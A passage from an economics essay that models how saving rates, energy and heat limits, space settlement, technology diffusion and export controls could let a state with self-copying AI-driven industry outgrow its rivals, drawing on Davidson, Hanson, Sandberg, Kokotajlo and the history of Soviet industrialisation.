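| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 |
| Solar power with four hours of storage, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 |

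The solar figure is optimistic for ordinary panels and batteries, because four hours of storage won't power a factory through the night. Binder's main estimate of r, 0.59 after lags, assumes only that mining and fuel become twice as costly. An economy that switched fully to nuclear or ordinary solar power would grow more slowly than this estimate implies.

For a while, a state could gain more by burning fossil fuels than by saving. At these rates, a state that burned cheap fuel and saved 57 per cent of its output would keep pace with a solar-powered state that saved everything. If the solar-powered state cares about the climate, it also suffers from its rival's emissions.

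### Sunlight and heat

Better panels can speed up growth, but the Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. That would take nearly a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet and require covering much of the ocean. Binder's plastic film, laid over all the world's land, would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times what the world uses now.

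If energy use grows in step with output, an economy with an r of 0.8 that reinvests everything uses 330 times as much energy after seven years and 3,000 times as much after ten. Greater efficiency could allow more output from the same energy, but much more so for some goods than for others. Davidson and colleagues think computers could eventually do about a million times as many calculations per joule. But the best iron and aluminium works already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and a self-copying industry consists largely of metal.

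Heat may impose a lower ceiling. The energy a factory uses ends up almost entirely as heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that this heat will be the main bottleneck on AI growth in the coming decades. They consider solar and wind power safe because these only redirect heat that the sun already supplies, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. They also fear that the climate could change abruptly past some threshold.

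How soon heat becomes a problem depends on how much energy people use compared with how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts, and people use about 18. Adding 1 per cent to the absorbed heat, or 1,200 terawatts, would have nearly two-thirds of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A nuclear-powered economy would reach that point at 67 times today's energy use. At 3,000 times today's use, it would warm the planet by 25 degrees or more.

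Solar power can also heat the planet, because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose the ground reflects 25 per cent of the light and the panels only 5 per cent. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, the panels add 40 watts of heat per square metre, as much as the electricity they deliver. A solar economy would then overheat the planet about as early as a nuclear one, unless people made other surfaces more reflective or shaded the Earth from space.

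Zhu and Zhu are therefore right that heat could become a limit within decades if industry copies itself. A full saver with an r of 0.8 would reach 67 times its original size in a little over five years. But industry could still double about six times before reaching the limit, which is enough for a large difference in saving to show.

Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, goes further and argues that physical limits rule out explosive growth altogether, because computers produce heat, people use more of them as they become more efficient, and faster product cycles use up more material. All of this is plausible, but the essay gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether these limits would prevent explosive growth or only end it later. Growth could not be explosive if the limit were twice today's output, but it could be for a time if the limit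 were 67 times today's output.

### When each state has its own territory

Suppose two states each own the same amount of land, and each can support an industry of at most size M. Growth slows in proportion to how much of the land is already in use, so a state with capital K and saving rate s grows according to

K' = s r K (1 − K/M)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use to describe the growth of an animal population on an island. At first K is small and the state grows at s × r. As K approaches M, growth slows to a stop, whatever the saving rate. In the next table, both states start at 1 per cent of their ceiling, with r = 0.8.

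| Years | Full saver, share of its ceiling | Half saver, share of its ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 3% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 55% | 10% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 97% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 15 | 100% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |

The full saver's lead peaks at 5.5 to 1 after six years and then shrinks to almost nothing. Once its land is full, the state has nothing left to invest in at home and might as well consume. In the long run, the size of a state's economy depends only on how much land it has and how well it uses it. A state with twice the land ends up with an economy twice as large, however little it saved on the way, so the full saver keeps its lead only if it buys or seizes more land while it is ahead.

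### When the states fill a common pool

The result is very different if both states draw on a single pool that belongs to whoever uses it first. Let x and y be the shares of the pool that the two states have filled. Each grows in proportion to its own size, its saving rate and the share that is still free:

x' = s₁ r x (1 − x − y)

y' = s₂ r y (1 − x − y)

Because the bracketed term is the same for both states, a state that saves everything always grows at twice the percentage rate of one that saves half. By the time the half saver has grown by a factor of m, the full saver has grown by a factor of m².

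Suppose each starts with 1 per cent of the pool. The pool is full when their shares add up to 100 per cent, so

m² + m = 100

which gives m = 9.5. The half saver ends up with about 10 per cent of the pool and the full saver with about 90. If each starts with 10 per cent, the equation is m² + m = 10, so m = 2.7 and the final split is 73 to 27.

| Full saver starts with | Half saver starts with | Full saver ends with | Half saver ends with |
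|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 73% | 27% |
| 1% | 10% | 38% | 62% |

The higher saving rate matters more when the pool starts out emptier, because growth has more time to compound. In the last row, the half saver has a tenfold head start and keeps most of the pool. Without a ceiling, the full saver would have overtaken the half saver in under six years.

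The split does not depend on the growth rate r. If copying were ten times slower, the pool would take ten times longer to fill and the split would be the same. A smaller gap in saving, however, makes the split much more even. If one state saves everything and the other saves 80 per cent, and each starts with 1 per cent of the pool, they end up with 70 and 30 per cent.

In the model, both states have the same r, neither can take what the other has already filled, and a state can claim part of the pool only by building on it. Saving rates are also assumed never to change, which is doubtful when both states can see the pool filling up. If r is 0.8 and each state starts with 1 per cent of the pool, a state that switches from saving half to saving everything after three years ends up with about a quarter of the pool, instead of the tenth it would get if it kept saving half.

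Most land on Earth already has an owner, so the model of separate territories fits land better. The planet's capacity to shed heat, however, is a common pool. Suppose everyone agrees to cap world energy use at 67 times today's level, and only two states grow, each starting with a quarter of today's energy use. The full saver would end up with 94 per cent of the heat budget and the half saver with 6, even if each owned half the world's land. The half saver would surely object, and it might refuse to respect a limit that its rival had almost used up.

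The deep seabed is another source of metals. One zone of the Pacific floor holds more nickel and cobalt than all known reserves on land, but the International Seabed Authority has not yet settled the rules for mining there.

### Unclaimed space

Space has by far the most resources, not least because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military strength to seize the resources of the solar system, which would leave it with more than 99.9 per cent of all resources. He distinguishes this route to dominance from the one in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger.

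Davidson doubts that this route would always favour the leader. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. He thinks the first country to arrive might have a large enough advantage to take nearly everything, but he leaves the question open.

Even a proportional division could make a lead permanent. Davidson's example is a country that has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is ahead. Once technology reaches its limits, other countries catch up and the lead disappears, unless the country has meanwhile claimed 90 per cent of the solar system. The same applies to a lead from saving. If the two states with separate territories divided space in proportion to their industry, the full saver would get 85 per cent of it if they did so in year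 six and 51 per cent if they did so in year twenty.

The date when space becomes usable could therefore matter more than the saving rate. A slower state has a strong interest in delaying the division of space, or in agreeing on equal shares before its rival pulls ahead.

In the common-pool model, the full saver could take nearly everything even if arriving first brings no special advantage. If each state starts with a billionth of the pool and fills it by copying, the half saver ends up with about 0.003 per cent. But the full saver would need about 26 years to fill the pool at r = 0.8, and the half saver would have to save only half throughout. If it saved 80 per cent instead, it would end up with between 1 and 2 per cent.

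Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum carries no heat away, so machines in space can cool only by radiation. A flat radiator at room temperature sheds about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a gigawatt of computing would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. Needing such large radiators makes equipment in space more expensive and lowers r, but it does so for both states.

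### Why expansion into space slows down

Growth by copying works as long as each new factory can find material and sunlight nearby. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that colonisation can't stay exponential, because every colony takes up space. If settlers spread outwards at speed v, after t years they can have reached at most a sphere of radius vt, with a volume of

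(4/3) π (vt)³

If ships spread outward at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t a year. That is 30 per cent after ten years but 0.3 per cent after a thousand, even if the ships travel at the speed of light. An economy that doubles every year soon fills the volume its ships have reached, and can then expand only as fast as they reach more.

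Within the solar system this hardly matters, since light crosses it in hours and the main delay is the months or years that cargo spends in transit. Between the stars, it limits what saving can achieve. If two states expand in opposite directions at the same top speed and one starts two years earlier, that state has only 0.6 per cent more volume after a thousand years. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same head start would make it five times as large as the other.

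Speed matters more than an early start. Because volume depends on the cube of speed, settlers who travel at 79 per cent of their rivals' speed reach only half as much. Saving can buy speed, though with diminishing returns. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its material into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

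v = √(1 − f²)

A state that has to put 60 per cent of its material into probes can launch them at 0.80 of the speed of light. With twice the material, the same probes take up 30 per cent and travel at 0.95. Doubling the material again raises the speed only to 0.99.

But if both states want the same stars, a small advantage in speed could be enough to win them. Sandberg shows that when each side can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send a slightly faster probe to every target and leave its rival with nothing. He assumes that nobody can profitably take a settled star, because the owner could destroy its resources first. Secrecy would help the poorer side, and so would a physical limit on speed, such as one set by dust between the stars, because the richer side could no longer use its extra wealth to get there first.

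Sandberg also finds that delaying a launch can be advantageous. Over a distance of a billion light years, a probe that is faster by a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. A state that spends another decade building industry at home can overtake one that launched at once, provided its probes are fast enough to make up the delay. For the same reason, a state can benefit from settling nearby systems first and using their resources to launch faster probes at distant ones.

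### Who ends up at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks what kind of settlers would be at the front of such an expansion after many generations. In his model, a seed (a small ship that can start a colony) lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows there for a time, and then uses its resources to launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so each goes to whoever lands first. Colonies want different things, which affects how long they stay and how many seeds they send.

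If a colony at the front launches enough seeds for more than one to survive on average, it could leave its oasis slightly earlier, launch slightly fewer seeds, and still have a surviving descendant. Colonies that did this would pull ahead of the others. This continues until only one seed from each oasis at the front survives on average. By then the settlers at the front are travelling as fast as they can without dying out, and they put everything they have into the next launch, because any colony that stopped to enjoy its oasis has long since fallen behind.

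Hanson's model is the extreme case of the argument for thrift, because the winner never consumes anything. But the winner may not own most of what it passes. The settlers at the front take whatever supports fast growth and leave slower resources, such as stars whose light would take too long to collect. Slower settlers could use these later. Hanson acknowledges that he doesn't model these later settlers carefully.

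Selection also takes many generations. Hanson's settlers make short hops from one oasis to the next, which gives differences between them time to build up. Sandberg replies that a civilisation could send probes directly to distant galaxies, with only a few generations of copying. A state launching such probes might be able to fix their instructions in advance, including one to stop and consume after launching the next probes. Consuming then would not put them behind in the race, since later launches from the same place could rarely catch up with the front.

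Hanson's result depends most on the absence of property rights. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Two governments on Earth could agree to divide the nearby stars before either launched anything. Colonies many light years apart would find this much harder, because a complaint about a broken agreement would take years to arrive, and a ship sent to enforce it would take longer.

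## How followers catch up with a leader

### What a head start is worth

When two countries have the same r, save the same share of their output and grow exponentially, the leader's head start stays constant. Suppose each saves half its output and has an r of 0.8, so both grow at 0.4 a year. If one starts two years before the other, it is 2.2 times as large when the other begins. Ten years later it is still 2.2 times as large and two years ahead.

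For a given lead in years, the leader is larger relative to the follower when both countries grow faster. If both grow continuously at a rate g, a leader D years ahead is e^(gD) times as large as the follower. With a two-year lead, the leader's output is 6 per cent larger if g is 0.03 a year and about five times as large if g is 0.8.

If growth speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of years behind the leader becomes smaller relative to it. Davidson gives the example of a country 50 per cent larger than its rival. At 3 per cent growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both then accelerate along the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings and the leader is 128 times as large. This assumes that the follower has to make every discovery for itself.

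### Why the second country can go faster

*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) traces the idea of catching up to Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who wrote about late industrialisers in 1962. A country that starts late can borrow the leader's methods, so it can build the newest kind of steelworks without first building the older kinds. Similarly, if the leader went through four generations of robot, a follower can tool up for the fourth without paying for the first three.

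A late starter also has newer machines on average, because the leader still owns some old ones. This advantage matters when the economy grows slowly but hardly at all when it grows fast. Ignoring wear, an industry that grows at 3 per cent a year has built only 6 per cent of its capital in the past two years. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, it has built 80 per cent in that time, so the leader's machines are nearly as modern as the follower's.

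Copying is also cheaper than discovery, since an engineer who knows that a design works doesn't have to try the ones that fail. But it can't be free. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why any country would pay for research if it could wait and get the results for free. They review several models in which countries still do research because imitation is expensive or slow. In one, by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, inventing costs less than copying in the leading country and more than copying in the follower. In another, by Jan Eeckhout and Boyan Jovanovic, imitators can use a new technology only after a delay, which is enough to make staying ahead worthwhile.

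### How far behind a follower settles

Nelson and Phelps introduced the standard model of catching up in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They wanted to explain why education is most valuable when technology is changing, and pointed to American agriculture, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt new methods first.

Let T be the best technology that anyone knows and A the technology that the follower actually uses. T grows at a rate λ whatever the follower does. Each year the follower closes a fraction φ of the distance between them:

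A' = φ(T − A)

The fraction φ is higher in a better-educated country. Dividing by A gives the follower's rate of improvement, φ(T − A)/A, which is high when the follower is far behind and falls as it gets closer. The follower settles where it improves exactly as fast as the frontier, so that

(T − A)/A = λ/φ, or A/T = φ/(φ + λ)

If the frontier advances by 2 per cent a year and φ is 5 per cent, the follower ends up at 71 per cent of the frontier. It never closes the remaining gap, because if the gap were any smaller, the follower would have less to copy and would improve more slowly than the leader.

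Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler version in which the follower uses the methods the leader had w years ago, so that A/T = e^(−λw). They thought it less realistic because the delay stays the same however profitable the new methods are.

Benhabib and Spiegel consider a different possibility, that a very backward country can't make use of the best methods at all. In their logistic version,

A'/A = g + c(1 − A/T)

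where g is the follower's own rate of invention and c is the most that copying can add to it. Even a follower with almost no technology improves by only g + c a year. If the frontier moves faster than that, the follower falls behind for good.

The next table shows where a follower with no inventions of its own ends up, as a share of the frontier. "Ten times as fast" means that φ and c rise to 50 per cent and the delay falls to one year.

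| Model | Frontier grows 2% a year | Frontier grows 20%, copying as before | Frontier grows 20%, copying ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson–Phelps, φ = 5% | 71% | 20% | 71% |
| Fixed delay of ten years | 82% | 14% | 82% |
| Logistic, c = 5% | 60% | falls towards zero | 60% |

In all three models, faster progress at the frontier does not worsen the follower's relative position if copying speeds up by as much. If copying stays at its old pace, the follower falls far behind, and in the logistic model it keeps falling further behind indefinitely.

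Benhabib and Spiegel tested the models on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries with less, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of data, and they don't present it as a formal test. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

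Schooling would matter less in an automated economy. A follower would instead need AI systems and machine tools good enough to use the designs it obtained. Without them, it could find catching up as hard as a country without schools did in 1960.

### Technology spreads, but thrift does not

In an ordinary economy, a follower that settles at 71 per cent of the leader's technology ends up somewhat poorer but grows at the same rate. In an AK economy, better methods raise r, so a lasting gap in technology causes a lasting gap in growth rates. If the leader's r is 0.8, the follower's is 71 per cent of that, and both save half their output, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows by a factor of 3.1 every ten years. The follower can keep up only by saving a larger share of its output.

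A follower may be able to reinvest a larger share of its output than the leader, because it doesn't have to make the discoveries itself. Suppose, for simplicity, that nobody consumes anything. The leader puts 20 per cent of its net output into research and reinvests 80 per cent, while the follower puts 5 per cent into copying and reinvests 95 per cent. If the follower copies so well that both have an r (yearly net output per unit of capital) of 0.8, the leader grows at 0.64 a year and the follower at 0.76. The follower then closes a fourfold lead in ln(4)/0.12 years, or about 12.

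The result depends heavily on how good the copies are.

| Follower's r, as a share of the leader's | Follower's growth rate | Years until a fourfold lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 | 12 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 17 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 32 |
| 84% | 0.64 | never |

The follower gains from imitating only if its r is more than about 84 per cent of the leader's. In the Nelson–Phelps model, that requires φ, the rate at which the follower closes the technology gap, to be over five times λ, the rate at which the leader's technology improves. An imitator that copies more slowly than this loses more from its worse machines than it saves on research.

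If the copies are perfect, however, the leader's research also advances its rival. If the leader also cut research to 5 per cent of output, and both countries kept using their existing methods, both would grow at 0.76 and the leader would stay four times as large. Each country would prefer the other to do the inventing, which could slow progress.

Diffusion makes r more equal across countries but doesn't change s. A government can steal the design of a better robot, but to match a rival's saving it has to persuade or force its own people to consume less. A country that is ahead because of its technology therefore loses its advantage as the technology spreads, while a country that saves more keeps growing faster even when everyone uses the same machines.

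The thrifty country may still lose some of its advantage through diffusion. Suppose the full saver builds so many factories that it learns to build them better and raises its r from 0.8 to 1.2. If the half saver learns nothing from this, their growth rates are 1.2 and 0.4 a year. If it copies everything, they are 1.2 and 0.6. Diffusion cuts the full saver's advantage from 0.8 a year to 0.6, which is still more than the 0.4 it had before the improvement. The gap widens because a higher r for both countries multiplies the difference in saving.

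So diffusion is a stronger objection to the claim that the first country with advanced AI will dominate than to the claim that the thriftiest country will.

### Could the leader in AI outgrow everyone else?

Davidson tests the first of these claims in an essay for Forethought. He expects that once machines let an economy turn output into more labour, its growth will speed up as it gets larger, though he notes that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate much. If every country followed the same accelerating path without trading with or copying the others, the largest economy would grow faster than the rest until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output.

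Countries that trade with one another share the benefits of size, so what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to stay ahead.

Davidson thinks a single country could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's, and Davidson calculates that an eightfold rise in that ratio would give the United States over 70 per cent of the total. China's output is a quarter of the rest of the world's, so the same rise would give it two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is not very reassuring for a would-be leader, however,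 because Britain's rise took four centuries and the country never produced close to half of the world's output.

A country that starts with less than half would also find it hard to bargain for more than half. Its share would shrink towards zero if it refused to trade, so threatening to refuse would give it little bargaining power. The same threat is serious from a country with more than half, because that country can grow faster alone than everyone else can together.

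But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places, including the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines the United States would have to reinvent if it stopped trading. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be very costly for everyone. He thinks a leader with more than half of world output could avoid most of the cost by threatening a break to negotiate better terms. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. The other countries could use the same years to replace what they bought from the leader, so gradual separation would favor the leader less than it first appears.

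Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to study how it works.

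Private firms have good reason to keep selling advanced machines abroad. If an American firm sells one to a German firm, both profit. Engineers elsewhere in Germany also learn how such machines work, which lowers America's share of future world output, but the seller bears almost none of that loss. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to block many sales that made the country richer.

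Davidson expects much of the new industry to be outside the leading country. AI that can do intellectual work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might show German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. A single company that controlled the AI could charge enough to keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German firms might keep most of the gains instead.

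Davidson takes the fear of setting a precedent less seriously, partly because the members of a bloc could use AI to make binding promises to stay together.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would try. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy.

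The American government restricts exports of AI chips but encourages other sales of American technology abroad. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Such exports bring in revenue and may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they give those countries something to copy.

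Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and began with $1 trillion of factories and robots. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of capital in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled once a year, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson thinks such fast copying is unlikely soon after AI matches human abilities, but he later added that it would be more plausible if the nine months began after AI had improved much further.

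### Does copying speed up as well?

A lead of a few months could be decisive if progress became fast enough. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, supposes that AI speeds up progress to 10 to 100 times its pace in the Industrial Revolution. He argues that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the new pace, a lead of between four months and three years would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the old one.

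Kokotajlo argued that a leader could keep such a lead because research would speed up far more than leaks, since the people and institutions that leak secrets would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy is far harder to seal than a single AI project. In the Nelson–Phelps model, his claim means that λ rises tenfold or more while φ barely changes, which would take the follower from 71 per cent of the frontier to 20 per cent or less.

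He later corrected this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows. Its rivals need three years to match it. If the world later discovers 1,000 ideas a year, mostly in public, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

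Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time between them shrinks. A leader can therefore keep a three-year lead only if it makes a large part of the world's progress itself and keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo still thought a company with 30 per cent of the strategically important research might have enough of an advantage.

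How quickly a follower can copy the leader's machines depends largely on its own AI. If that AI is nearly as good as the leader's, the follower can study an imported robot about as quickly as the leader can design the next one, partly because it starts from a working example. Copying then speeds up along with invention. If only the leader has such AI, the follower's human engineers have to work out the robot's design at the pace they did before AI, and the leader may have stopped making it by the time they can build it. Automated research might also give spies fewer people to recruit. A lead in AI is therefore more durable than a lead in any particular machine that AI has helped to design.

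### What export controls can do

Controls on AI chips slow copying by denying the follower the computing power it needs to study and use new designs. Suppose the leader that spends 20 per cent of its output on research raises its r by 10 per cent a year as a result. When the leader's r is 0.8, a follower that is one year behind and reinvests 95 per cent of its output has a growth rate 0.05 a year higher than the leader's, so it slowly catches up. If controls put the follower two years behind, its growth rate is 0.02 a year lower than the leader's, and it slowly falls further behind.

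The leader also loses some trade because of the controls. If that lowers the leader's r by 5 per cent and the follower suffers only the delay, the follower starts catching up again. So it matters whether a government can choose controls that hurt its rival's industry more than its own.

Controls are much less effective against a country that is ahead because it saves more. To keep a full saver from outgrowing it, a half saver would have to hold the full saver's r to half its own. If r rises by 10 per cent a year, that means keeping the full saver's methods about seven years out of date. A government is unlikely to manage this for long against a large industrial rival, especially one that can do its own research.

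### When cheap labour stops helping

Besides copying, poor countries have caught up by combining cheap labour with imported machines. Trammell and Patel point out that the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest for about 75 years.

Suppose a poor country uses the same technology as a rich one but has an eighth as much capital per worker. In Solow's model, with an exponent of one third on capital, its output per worker is half the rich country's, and each unit of its capital produces four times as much. If both countries save the same share of income, the poor country's capital grows four times as fast, so it catches up.

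If machines replace workers entirely, each unit of capital produces the same amount in both countries, which removes the force that used to close the gap between them. The poor country's income per person falls to an eighth of the rich country's and stays there, making the gap four times as wide as before. Trammell and Patel take this point from a 2021 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

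A country with valuable resources might still gain ground. American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates largely because of its oil, rather than the number or skill of its workers. A poor country could also save more. If r is 0.8 and it saves everything while the rich country saves half, it closes an eightfold gap in a little over five years. But people who live on an eighth of a rich country's income can't easily give up most of what they consume.

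This argument and Davidson's expectation that new industry will spread around the world apply to different stages, though they seem to contradict each other. While robots are scarce, AI depends on human labor and existing factories, and countries that have them can demand a share of the gains. Once machines can do the physical work too, workers no longer attract investment. The longer the first stage lasts, the more industry followers can build before they lose that advantage.

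*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models the transition between these stages. In the model, machines keep getting cheaper, and firms automate each task once a machine costs less than a worker, so low wages delay automation. The accompanying essay, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year, which saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle but not one who earns $2,000 in Lilongwe. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country automates about ten years later.

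In the central scenario, the rich countries take 15 years to automate and end up growing at 18 per cent a year, while poor countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, people in the poor countries have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. At ordinary growth rates, a ten-year delay would reduce their income much less. The Industrial Revolution had a similar effect over a longer period. Britain's output per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now.

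The assumption of a fixed delay applies to firms that want to make a profit. A government that wants industrial power could install robots long before they became cheaper than its workers, losing money at first so that its industry could start copying itself sooner. China or India might do this, but a small, poor country would struggle to pay for the first machines.

Foreign investors could pay for them instead, but would want to build where returns were highest. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, model a world in which capital moves freely and tends to flow to countries with the best technology. In their scenario of transformative automation, capital's share of income rises ten times as fast as it has recently. By 2100 the United States produces 25.3 per cent of world output and China 16.9 per cent.

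The American lead in this model depends on the assumption that China narrows the technological gap but does not close it by the end of the century. If China did close it, capital would have less reason to flow to the United States. Even with this assumption, the American share of world output in 2100 is only about as large as it is today, far below the half that Davidson's argument requires.

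## High-saving states in history

No state has yet had an industry that could copy itself, but several have held consumption down for decades to build factories faster. Some rose in rank among states, and some grew quickly for a generation and then stalled. Others saved a great deal and lent much of it abroad, sometimes to countries that later fought or overtook them.

Historical investment figures are usually shares of total output and include the replacement of worn-out capital. They are therefore usually higher than the saving rate, s, which excludes replacement. They also include factories that foreigners paid for.

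### Machines that make machines

In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an engineer at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, published a theory of how a country could industrialise by putting machine-building first. Ellman (2018), in *Fel’dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich*, calls him the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy and says the Stalinists cut his work short. Few Western economists knew of the theory until Evsey Domar rediscovered it in 1957.

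*Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) describes one sector that makes machines for both sectors and another that makes consumer goods. Machines can't move between sectors once installed, so the planner's main decision is what share, α, of new machines to put back into machine-making. If each unit of capital in machine-making produces *a* units of new capital a year, that sector grows at an annual rate of α × *a*.

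Suppose capital in either sector produces 40 per cent of its own value each year and never wears out. The country starts with 10 units of capital in machine-making and 90 in consumer industry. The table compares a planner who puts a quarter of new machines back into machine-making with one who puts three-quarters back.

| Years | Machines made, α = 25% | Consumption, α = 25% | Machines made, α = 75% | Consumption, α = 75% |
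|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 7 | 44 | 18 | 41 |
| 10 | 11 | 57 | 80 | 61 |
| 15 | 18 | 78 | 360 | 155 |

Under the second plan, consumption grows more slowly at first, catches up after 8.6 years, and then pulls far ahead. It never falls under either plan. In the long run, the share of output that goes into new capital settles at α, so growth is again s × r.

Feldman's result depends on the assumption that both sectors can always hire as many workers as they need. The Soviet Union met that condition for a time with peasants, and a self-copying industry would meet it with robots.

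### The Soviet investment drive

The first Soviet Five-Year Plan began in 1928. According to Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, farming's share of the labour force fell from 74 per cent that year to 54 per cent in 1940. Over the same period, pig iron output rose 4.5-fold and machine tool output rose 20-fold.

The economic historian Robert Allen is the best-known defender of the strategy, though not of the dictatorship. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, which summarises his book *Farm to Factory* (2003), he simulates the Soviet economy with a fifty-equation model based on Feldman's. He varies the share of machinery and other producer goods used to make more of them, which was 7 per cent in the 1920s and 23 per cent by the mid-1930s. He also varies how the state treated farms and firms. Under "soft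 budgets", firms had to meet output targets and could hire workers even at a loss, while under "hard budgets" they hired only workers whose output covered their wages.

The table gives the model's output for 1939 in billions of 1937 roubles. Actual output was 201 in 1928 and 345 in 1939.

| Share of producer goods reinvested | Hard budgets | Soft budgets, peasant farms | Soft budgets, collective farms |
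|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 241 | 285 | 270 |
| 23% | 290 | 348 | 365 |

A higher rate of reinvestment raised 1939 output by 21 to 35 per cent, depending on the other policies. Allen attributes this to a large surplus of workers in the countryside, who could staff new factories without reducing farm output much. While the surplus lasted, output grew as fast as capital. The early Soviet Union is therefore probably the nearest historical case to an AK economy, in which output stays proportional to capital.

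The simulation can't prove this, because Allen built the surplus of workers into the model. Cheremukhin and colleagues explain the same years differently in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*. They find that monopolies and barriers to entry had kept Tsarist Russia from industrialising, and that Soviet industry grew mainly because those barriers fell, while productivity did badly.

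Stalin's government paid for part of the drive by forcing peasants onto collective farms and taking their grain. The famine that followed in 1932 and 1933 killed at least five million people. In Allen's model, output in 1939 was only 5 per cent larger with collectivisation than it would have been with the same investment and peasant farms. He calls collectivisation and political repression "human catastrophes that brought at most meagre economic returns". If he is right, the growth did not require the famine.

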